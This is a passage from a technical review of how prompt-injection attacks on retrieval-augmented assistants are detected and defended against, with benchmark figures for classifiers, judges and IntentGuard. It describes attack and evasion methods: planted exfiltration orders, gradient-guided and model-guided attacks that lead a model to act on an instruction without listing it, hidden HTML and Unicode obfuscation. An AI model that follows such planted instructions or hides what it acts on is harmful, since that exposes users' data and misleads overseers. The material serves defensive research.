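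A more demanding test would include many harmless passages whose instructions serve the user's request. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build such a test for eight areas, including coding, shopping and teaching. Some texts contain an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, some contain one that supports it (such as a grammar checker's advice to simplify complex sentences), and the rest contain no instruction.

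Their classifier, AlignSentinel, uses the attention weights of an open language model. For each token i in the retrieved text x and each token j in the user's request s, it collects the weights from every layer and attention head in a vector z_ij. The simpler of its two versions averages these vectors,

z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ z_ij

where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens. A small neural network then assigns z̄ to one of the three kinds of text. This works because text with a conflicting instruction pays less attention to the request. On assistants absent from its training data, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of the conflicting instructions in any area and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the other texts. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed between 70% and 100%, which fits its narrow definition of an attack.

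These results support judging instructions by how they relate to the request, but the benchmark may be easy. Jia and colleagues also retrained a more conventional detector on the same examples, and it missed nothing in five of the eight areas and at most 17% in the others. GPT-4o may have written the conflicting instructions in a recognisable style. But AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use tasks of IHEval, a benchmark from another group, which suggests that it learned more than that style.

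### Comparing tasks instead of wording

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) compares tasks rather than wording, because an attacker can phrase the same task in countless ways. It uses a general-purpose language model to summarise the developer's instructions and the user's prompt as tasks of two to five words each. The model then marks each task in the user's prompt as related or unrelated to the developer's tasks, and one unrelated task is enough to flag the prompt. For an assistant that manages email, "reply to email" would be related, while a request for a secret access token would be unrelated however the attacker phrased it.

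Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier Prompt Guard 2 until it made no errors on an existing collection of attacks. When they changed the content of the attacks but kept their structure, it missed 85% of the altered attacks.

The researchers built a benchmark with three levels of difficulty to test their own method. The easy level uses known attack techniques, with one task per prompt. The medium level adds newer techniques, such as emotional pressure, and the hard level mixes legitimate and injected tasks in one prompt. PromptArmor, the judge that copies out suspected injections, missed 3.7% of attacks at the easy level, 12% at the medium level and 35% at the hard level. Another detector, DataSentinel, made no errors at the easy level, but at the hard level it flagged every harmless prompt and missed 28% of the attacks. That is worse than flagging at random, so the result may partly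 reflect how the researchers built the prompts or ran the detector.

PromptSleuth's results depend on the model that writes the summaries. With GPT-5-mini, the detector missed less than 0.1% of attacks on the full benchmark and flagged less than 0.1% of harmless prompts. With GPT-4.1-mini, it missed 0.09% of attacks but flagged 14.5% of harmless prompts. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for assistants that use tools such as email and calendars, the GPT-5-mini version missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs, while PromptArmor missed 11.7% and flagged 3.6%. The AgentDojo figures deserve more weight because Wang and colleagues designed the other benchmark alongside the detector.

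The more accurate version, which uses GPT-5-mini, took 13.6 seconds per check, while a trivial question to the same model took 5.6 seconds. With GPT-4.1-mini, a check took 1.8 seconds. Wang and colleagues recommend GPT-4.1-mini as the best balance of speed, accuracy and cost, although it has a higher false-alarm rate.

Asking a model to explain its decisions did not reliably help. With explanations, GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate rose from zero to 14.9%, and each check took nearly twice as long. This gives some support to Rai's proposal for a faster nokast-secureRAG that outputs only a label, although a model trained to write explanations first may respond differently.

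PromptSleuth compares a developer's instructions with a user's prompt. A RAG developer would have to adapt it to compare the user's question with the retrieved passage. This could increase false alarms, because most passages contain information rather than tasks. GPT-4.1-mini's false alarms arose mainly when it misclassified task-like text inside the data as an injected task, and a company wiki is full of such text.

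Summarising also removes details that can matter. AgentDojo includes attacks that change a request for the cheapest hotel into one for the most expensive. Both can become "book hotel" in a short summary, so the detector finds no conflict. Longer summaries would keep the difference, but also more of the wording that the method is meant to ignore.

### Tracing the instructions that a model plans to follow

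A planted instruction does harm only if the model acts on it. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents IntentGuard, which detects intent by checking whether the model answering the user is about to follow an instruction from untrusted data. A harmless instruction that the model would ignore, such as a professor's homework submission rules in an email the user wants summarised, should not raise an alarm.

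IntentGuard works with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that commits it to listing the instructions it will follow. When the model is about to end its reasoning, IntentGuard makes it write a revised list, in case those instructions have changed. The prompt also includes a worked example in which a planted instruction is missing from the first list but appears in the second, which teaches the model to report late changes. A program then combines both lists.

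IntentGuard then looks for the source of each listed instruction. It moves a window half the length of the instruction across the prompt, an eighth of the instruction's length at a time, and measures how many words the window and the instruction share. It treats windows with a similarity of at least 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as the source. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, this search took less than a tenth of a second. If the source overlaps with untrusted text, IntentGuard either asks the user for confirmation or masks the suspicious text and runs the model again.

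Suppose a user asks how to claim a train fare, and a retrieved passage contains a planted order to email the user's travel history to a stranger. If the model's list of instructions includes both the user's request and the planted order, IntentGuard traces the order to the passage and masks it. The model then answers from the remaining text.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen3-32B with the masking version of the defence:

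| Method of attack | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, IntentGuard | Mind2Web, undefended | Mind2Web, IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 46.8% | 4.3% | 46.2% | 5.2% |
| Beam search over candidate texts | 48.2% | 3.9% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| Search guided by the model's gradients | 62.4% | 3.9% | 63.5% | 5.6% |
| Repeated revision by an attacking model | 72.3% | 9.2% | 100.0% | 8.5% |

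Kang and colleagues adapted the three search methods to the defence. They used beam search and gradient search to try to make the model skip its reasoning or write a clean list before taking the attacker's action. The third method used an attacking model that could read the target's reasoning and revised the planted text so that the target would carry out the action without listing it. This method succeeded most often, but still failed in over 90% of attempts. Against PromptArmor, the same kind of attacker succeeded in about 66% of attempts on AgentDojo and 67% on Mind2Web. IntentGuard gave similar protection to a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, where attacks succeeded 4.7% to 10.9% of the time.

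The defence raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. It lowered the task completion rate in only one of four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%.

IntentGuard's main weakness is that it relies on the protected model to list the instructions it plans to follow. It cannot trace the source of an instruction that the model leaves out. Kang and colleagues checked these lists during the attack by the revising model, counting both the user's instructions and the planted ones. Of all these instructions, the protected model followed 30.2% in total and 10.9% without listing them. Its lists therefore omitted over a third of the instructions it followed.

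IntentGuard also acts later than a passage filter, after the planted text has entered the prompt, so that text can influence the reasoning IntentGuard inspects. The system can still stop an email or a payment if it checks the list before carrying out the action, but it cannot remove the planted text from the store. The developer must also be able to read and alter the model's reasoning while the model is generating it, which is possible with an open model but not with a service that hides the reasoning.

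### When the user asks the model to follow a document

These methods use the user's request to decide which instructions are legitimate. This works well for a factual question, because someone who asks when the canteen opens has not asked the assistant to send an email. It works much less well for a request such as "follow the steps in this document".

Every step in the document fits that request. If somebody has added a step that sends a copy of the completed form to an outside address, nokast-secureRAG can catch it only by finding a conflict between the step and the request, and there may be none. PromptSleuth could mark the step as related to the request for the same reason. Their designers did not report tests on such requests, so how often this happens is unknown.

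IntentGuard would make the opposite error. It treats every instruction from untrusted data as malicious, so it would treat the legitimate steps as attacks too. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a user who wants an assistant to complete the to-do items in an email. They argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the relevant text as trusted, which the confirmation mode allows. But a user who approves a whole document also approves any step an attacker has planted in it. Approving each step separately would be safer, provided the user reads them all.

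One defence tested in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) states the assumption in its strictest form, telling the assistant that "only the current user turn issues commands" and that content from tools is information. Taken literally, this rule stops the assistant from following instructions in a document even when the user has told it to, while a looser reading lets the user's command extend to whatever the document contains.

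Most benchmarks avoid this difficulty because their harmless data contains few useful instructions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that an assistant can complete only by following at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Without a defence, an assistant based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. It completed none with Protect AI's classifier and 10% with PIGuard. Li had helped develop PIGuard, so its low score did not come from a competitor.

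Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the classifiers' inability to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. The data format may also have contributed. AgentDyn presents web pages as realistic HTML, and Liu found that markup alone made PIGuard flag many more harmless files. Both classifiers also judge the text without the user's request, so the result does not show how a task-aware classifier would perform.

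The CaMeL defence tests the assumption more directly because it turns the user's request into a fixed program before the assistant reads any outside data, so the request alone determines which actions are possible. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four main models, and no attack succeeded either. Earlier benchmarks had hidden this weakness. In AgentDojo, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan in response to what it reads, so IntentGuard's lack of false alarms there is also less reassuring. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with its own benchmark, likewise found that defences struggle to distinguish legitimate responses to new information from manipulation.

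Whether an instruction should be trusted often depends on who wrote it. Li and colleagues point out that the same words can be trustworthy in a shop's official interface and suspect in a customer's review. The user's question and the words of the passage may not reveal the difference. Source labels like Sheltron's can't settle this because they give the kind of source, not the author. On a wiki page that the whole company can edit, the system would need information about who added each step and whether the user meant to trust that person.

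## Detection rates and false alarms on retrieved text

Developers usually choose an intent classifier by its score on a public test collection. In 2025, for example, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails and concluded from results on the BIPIA collection that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Liu tested how well such scores predict a detector's performance on other data. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

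The likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it classifies in use. Every retrieval system has its own mixture of manuals, emails and tables, so some shift is unavoidable.

### Replaying tool calls

Measuring false alarms requires text known to be harmless, and measuring detection requires knowing which texts contain an attack. Liu obtained both from AgentDojo without running a language model. Each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, such as a calendar search followed by an email. Liu's program made these calls in an environment without attacks and saved the tools' 339 outputs, which were therefore all harmless.

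Liu then placed an attack at every point where AgentDojo allows one and repeated the calls. An output counted as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean environment, and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first searched each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the search missed every copy of one of the attacks. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms. Three attack wordings produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones.

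A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu collected 1,533 harmless outputs from it, then planted InjecAgent attacks in its product names, which a marketplace seller could write, and collected 584 injected outputs. The third collection, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with attacks inserted at the start, middle or end. Liu took 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 injected ones from it.

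Like retrieved passages, tool outputs bring other people's text into the prompt. But AgentDojo's outputs are mostly records, lists and confirmations, and τ-bench's are database entries, whereas a document store holds a lot of prose. Liu's further set of 7,504 harmless extracts from README files, business emails and educational web pages is a closer match for measuring false alarms. The extracts are 80 to 220 words long, about the size of a passage. BIPIA's emails and programming answers are probably the closest match for measuring detection. None of these tests includes a search step, so the planted text never had to outrank harmless documents.

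### Results for the fifteen detectors

The table shows five of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, including Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, both released in 2026 to screen outside content that reaches AI assistants. The two false-alarm columns use the default threshold of 0.5. The detection columns use a separate threshold for each collection, set to allow 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, AgentDojo | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
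|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Many false alarms came from text that contains no instructions. One AgentDojo tool returns a short message confirming a password change, and PIGuard gave that message a score of 1.00.

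Detectors that raised more false alarms on AgentDojo's tool outputs also tended to raise more on τ-bench's, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). False alarms on prose were a poor predictor of false alarms on tool outputs. Protect AI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on the system's own text, which takes little effort because it requires no attacks.

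Detection rates were much less stable across benchmarks. Their rank correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which could easily arise by chance with fifteen detectors. The detector Prismor caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo but only 15.2% of those in τ-bench, while Sheltron's rate rose from 20.1% to 95.2%.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate because many harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, and a threshold high enough to let those outputs through also let through nearly all the attacks. Removing the field names from the records cut false alarms at the default threshold to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks at a 1%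 false-alarm rate.

The detection rates are somewhat inflated because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts that appear in the test, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. The thresholds also depend on only about six texts (1% of 585). One of Liu's two task-aware judges caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's attacks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2% because a few harmless outputs had high scores.

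The judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did, and no more than 15% on BIPIA. Giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier that can accept it, did not help either. Detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and false alarms on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for that kind of input. The result is weak evidence about classifiers trained on questions and passages together, such as nokast-secureRAG.

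### Why the form of the training text matters

PIGuard's published training data explain its success on BIPIA. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and programming answers), some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found exact copies of 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, but none from the test half.

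The 95.1% detection rate covers only attacks from the test half, which PIGuard had not seen in training, so it does not reflect memorisation. Including the attacks it had trained on raised the rate only to 97.9%. PIGuard did benefit from the fact that both halves came from the same generator and were inserted into the same kinds of document. By contrast, training on InjecAgent's attacks as short prompts had not helped it find those attacks in product names.

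Horizon-Labs's developers, by contrast, used public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of these datasets and found no attack text from BIPIA or the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, yet Horizon-Labs did best on the agent benchmarks. Like its training data, they contain instructions embedded in structured output. Its detection rate was 37.7% on BIPIA, where the emails and programming answers look different.

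Detection also depends on how the attack is worded. AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model and often tell it to ignore its instructions, much like the prompts people type into chatbots. That would explain why Prismor, whose developers trained it on prompts, did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench. It would also explain how Prompt Guard 2, which looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions, caught 69.4%.

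This evidence is suggestive but does not come from a controlled experiment. Only two of the fifteen detectors have public training data that Liu could search, and the search found only exact copies. A direct test would train the same classifier twice on the same attacks, once as bare prompts and once inside documents. Still, the explanation accounts for detectors failing in opposite directions, which a general difference in quality would not.

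Nearly every detector missed most of BIPIA's planted requests for unrelated but harmless tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of them and the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, but no other method that Liu compared caught more than 20%. These requests have none of the signs of theft or sabotage that a classifier might have learned to recognise.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured distribution shift by training new detectors. Its 18 datasets contained about 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, indirect injections, requests for harmful content, and ordinary emails and prompts. The main detector, which was much like PIShield, was a linear classifier that used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

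Researchers commonly test intent classifiers by cross-validation. They pool all the datasets, divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with a stricter method, which leaves out a whole dataset, trains on the rest and tests on the one left out.

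The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points with activations from three other language models.

Part of the gap may arise because some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text. If every message in one company's email archive is harmless, a classifier can learn to rely on the archive's style instead of the content. A separate classifier using the same activations identified which dataset a text came from 89% of the time. But the gap still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for distribution shift,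 and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Detection rates on held-out data varied widely, even among indirect injections. The Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks but 71.4% of those in LLMail, a collection of malicious emails. A similar classifier using activations from a small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The Llama-based classifier also falsely flagged 0.4% of one set of everyday instructions and 17.4% of harmless business emails from Enron. An operator who indexed a company's mail would see a false alarm rate closer to 17.4%, whatever the average across datasets. PIShield has a similar design, so its low published error rates also need checking on held-out data.

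Fomin also tested two ready-made classifiers. The second version of Protect AI's classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless texts and caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, but only 8% of indirect injections. A Deepset classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Flagging texts at random at that rate would catch 82.4% of attacks, so the classifier did better than chance, but it raised too many false alarms to be usable as a filter. Liu excluded a Deepset classifier from the main comparison because it flagged every README extract.

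A judge's results can change just as much without any change in the model. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts for the same task:

| Prompt | Detection of indirect injections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

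Naming the threat improved both error rates. The analyst role mostly made the judge more likely to flag text, and with that role it flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A published detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. Fomin treats each prompt as having a fixed balance between missed attacks and false alarms, because the judge returned only a verdict. Liu's method avoids this restriction by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", if the operator has access to them.

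### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A detector's performance also depends on which harmless texts the test contains. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares detectors on several collections, including a conventional set of 3,986 prompts, half of them attacks, and a harder set that combines 339 attacks with the 339 harmless but suspicious-looking NotInject sentences.

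The main measure was macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of texts given that label that belong to the class with the share of the class that the detector finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for attacks and harmless texts. The second version of Protect AI's detector scored 0.72 on the conventional set, close to the best result, but 0.45 on the harder one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 33.3% of attacks in the conventional set and 0.3% in the harder one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the attacks in the harder set.

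The ranking of classifiers could also depend on the measure used. On the harder set, a simple classifier based on word counts had a macro-F1 of 0.81, against 0.73 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word-count classifier 23%. DeBERTa's detection rate varied greatly between the three training samples, so its lead is uncertain.

Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration, a mismatch between scores and real probabilities, may explain the weak results at low false-alarm rates. They recommend testing temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before computing the score. This can help an operator choose a threshold in advance, but it cannot raise the detection rate at exactly 1% false alarms. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how the detector ranks the texts, and dividing by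 a positive constant does not change the ranking. A detector that ranks harmless text above attacks needs better training data or more context.

The test texts were prompts, so the exact figures do not apply to stored passages. Security manuals and support pages raise the same problem, however, because they also use the vocabulary of attacks. Akinrele and Gowda advise developers of RAG systems to give more weight to tests on injections than to broad tests of harmful requests.

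### When harmless passages change the verdict

Retrieved text can also affect a classifier meant to judge something else. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied guardrails that decide whether a user's request or a model's answer is harmful. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models prompted to do the same job.

Each guardrail classified 6,795 harmful requests twice, first without added text and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each request, as a RAG system would add them. The passages did not make any request less harmful, so the classification should have stayed the same. It changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guardrails. Of these changes, 72% were from a correct classification to a wrong one.

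When the guardrails judged answers instead, the added passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and irrelevant passages also caused it.

Encyclopedia text seems to push the guardrails towards a verdict of "safe", which reduces false alarms but also makes them miss more harmful requests. With 1,569 harmless requests, the guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Two simple remedies did little. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer cut the rate of changed verdicts by 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails judging requests,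 a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

She et al. did not test injection classifiers, so their 8% to 11% range does not estimate how often those classifiers would fail. But an injection classifier that scores several passages together has a similar problem, since the attack may be one sentence among a thousand harmless words. Joint scoring is still useful against instructions split across passages, but a low joint score is a poor reason to overrule a high score for one passage.

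### How many alarms are real

An operator also needs to know how common attacks are. If a share p of passages is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of flags that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a store holds a million passages, of which 100 are malicious. At Horizon-Labs' detection rate on AgentDojo, 82.2%, the classifier would flag about 82 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would also flag 9,999 harmless passages, so fewer than one in 100 flags would be real. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged passage would need 168 hours, and about 18 malicious passages would still be in the store. At Horizon-Labs' detection rate on BIPIA, 37.7%, the classifier would flag only about 38 of the malicious passages.

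The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half the flags to mark real injections. The published tests are too small to demonstrate a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A test would need about 36,500 harmless passages, with no false alarms, to rule out a rate above 0.008% with the same confidence.

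A large collection from a working product shows a similar pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on pages that a browser assistant read over about a year. It combines the roughly 603,000 pages that the assistant's injection classifier flagged with a sample that matched telltale patterns, for a total of 1,092,957 pages after deduplication. Three language models judged each page twice, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) received at least four of six votes for containing an active injection.

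Even if all those pages came from the classifier's flags, at most about 11% of its flags were real injections. The developers may have deliberately set a low threshold, and the three models could have made mistakes. Still, real injections were a small minority even among pages that had already looked suspicious.

More capable models still raise false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the page format, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged between 3.8% and 4.8%. Their accuracy on HTML pages implies that Opus 5.5 also missed more attacks, catching about 80% compared with about 97% for Astra. The harmless pages were unusually difficult to classify because each was a copy of an attacked page with only the injection missing. False alarm rates on an ordinary document store could be lower.

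Chen and colleagues also trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pages from the collection they used to test it, which gave it an advantage like PIGuard's on BIPIA. It flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML but 7.40% of the same pages in Markdown, so developers who convert pages before indexing them should measure false alarms on the converted text.

### From false alarms to blocked tasks

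The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Liu counted an assistant's task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless outputs. If false alarms were independent and occurred at rate f per output, a task with n harmless outputs would be blocked with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for a document split into windows.

AgentDojo has 339 outputs for 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. Protect AI's classifier flagged 30.1% of the outputs, so the formula predicts that 1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5, or about 71%, of tasks would be blocked. Liu measured 69.1%. The formula also predicts about 71% for PIGuard, but the measured figure was 59.8%, probably in part because PIGuard's false alarms tended to fall in the same tasks. Using the average of 3.5 outputs also makes the prediction slightly too high when the number of outputs varies between tasks.

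A RAG system can drop a flagged passage and answer from the others. If it retrieves five passages per question and the classifier has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 4.9% of questions lose at least one harmless passage. With a 30.1% false-alarm rate, about 83% do. Often another passage contains the same information, so the user doesn't notice.

These averages don't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. A classifier that reads only the passage gives it the same score every time, so it repeats its mistakes on the same passages. If it wrongly flags the only page that explains how to claim a train fare, every employee who asks about train fares gets an answer without that page until somebody corrects the error.

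## Why disguised text gets past classifiers

Distribution shift can happen by accident, but an attacker can also create it deliberately through obfuscation. This means changing how a text is written or encoded so that the classifier misclassifies it but the language model can still interpret it. Obfuscation fails if the text is too garbled for the language model to interpret or if the classifier still detects the instruction.

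Obfuscation is possible because the classifier and the language model process the same text differently. If an attacker replaces some letters of a telltale word with lookalikes from another alphabet, the tokenizer splits the word into fragments that were rare in the classifier's training data, as it does when spaces are inserted. The word therefore adds little to the injection logit, and the score falls towards that of an ordinary page. A large language model was trained on far more text, including misspellings and mixed alphabets, and can often infer the word from its context. Detectors such as PIShield, which use a large model's activations, ought to narrow this gap. However, a single pass over the passage may not expose an instruction that the model can recover only by working through several steps.

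Hiding a text is different from encoding it, though people often treat the two as the same. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies planted instructions along nine dimensions, two of which capture this difference. One is whether the text appears in the view that a person inspects. The other is whether a person who sees the text can understand it without translating or decoding it. A command in an HTML comment is hidden, but anyone who opens the page's source can read it. An encoded string in the middle of a page is visible, but most people can't understand it.

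A classifier that receives extracted text can score white words on a white background like any others, even though a person can't see them. Altering the letters in a sentence may make it unfamiliar to the classifier while it still looks normal to a person. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues point out that an AI agent may also understand languages and encodings that a detector built on DeBERTa does not. They add that encoded text may still be blocked, because a filter can reject a string simply for looking suspicious.

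### Text that a page does not display

An attacker can use a page's formatting to hide a sentence, and the program that extracts the page's text determines whether the classifier receives it. The attack can get past the classifier if the classifier scores only the visible text but the language model later receives the raw HTML, which includes the hidden sentence.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how often disguised text affects a RAG system's answers. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and used five methods to plant instructions in them: hidden page elements, text positioned off the screen, alt text (which describes an image in words), ARIA labels (which describe page elements to screen readers), and zero-width characters (which take up no space on the screen).

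The researchers then tested two cleaning steps. Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the markup, while normalising converts variant characters to standard forms and strips invisible ones. A third defence required every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage. The pipeline had no classifier, so the table gives attack success rates, not evasion rates:

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All three defences |
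|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitising barely helped against zero-width characters, and normalising barely helped against hidden elements, so a system that indexes web pages needs both. Neither helped much with ARIA labels, presumably because the sanitiser left them in place for people who use screen readers. Using the better cleaning step for each row would give an average of about 10%, so the citation rule probably accounts for most of the further drop to 4.7%.

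On 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, the three defences together cut the attack success rate from 22.7% to 4.3%. The language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may follow planted instructions at different rates. The benefit of sanitising depends less on the model, because no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its prompt.

The measured drawbacks were small. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of 1,005 milliseconds. With both cleaning steps, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Search quality on clean pages also fell slightly, with mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result) going from 0.462 to 0.450. Losses in particular stores can be larger than these averages. If a manual explains a procedure in diagrams,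 for instance, removing the alt text may leave no text for the search to match.

A more selective remedy is to compare the text a reader would see with the text extracted from the page. A program renders the page as a browser would and records the visible text. The classifier can then separately score any words that appear only in the extracted copy. This can catch a hiding method that the sanitiser's rules do not cover. However, rendering every page takes far more computing than parsing it, and the comparison would also pick out text that many legitimate sites keep in collapsed menus or tabs. It also does not address attacks in visible text, and 49% of the attacks that still succeeded in Guo and Wei's tests were instructions in the ordinary body text.

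### Altered and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, contains more than 150,000 characters. Many look alike, and some are invisible. An attacker can substitute or insert such characters so that a sentence looks much the same to a person but reaches the classifier as a string of unfamiliar fragments. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that character-level changes produced average evasion rates from about 20% to 88% across the guardrails they tested for prompt injection.

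The standard countermeasure is Unicode normalisation, usually in a form called NFKC, which replaces variants such as full-width letters with their plain equivalents. NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because that is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin "a", and does not remove zero-width characters. A developer therefore also has to add a table of look-alike letters and a step that removes invisible characters. Normalising added only 5 milliseconds to the median response time in Guo and Wei's pipeline.

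The main drawback of normalising text is damage to legitimate content. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, which could ruin a page of engineering data. Persian uses a zero-width character inside many words, and several Indian scripts use others to select the right letter shapes, so removing all zero-width characters introduces spelling errors. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would corrupt a Russian page. Guo and Wei did not measure the effect on multilingual text.

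Code raises a similar problem because a program may depend on the exact characters in a string. If a developer therefore exempts code blocks from normalisation, disguised text in those blocks gets through. Altered or invisible characters in code accounted for 31% of the attacks that got past Guo and Wei's defences.

To avoid the damage, a system can normalise only the copy that the classifier scores and give the language model the original. It should then score the original as well, because some invisible characters can carry a message that normalisation would delete from the classifier's copy but that the language model would still receive. Using the higher of the two scores closes this gap, but it doubles the classifier's work and raises an alarm whenever either copy scores above the threshold.

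A narrower check flags words that mix alphabets. A Russian page may contain both Cyrillic and Latin words, but a single word rarely contains both alphabets. This check causes far fewer problems with multilingual text than replacing letters does, although it will flag some scientific terms and brand names.

### Training on disguised attacks

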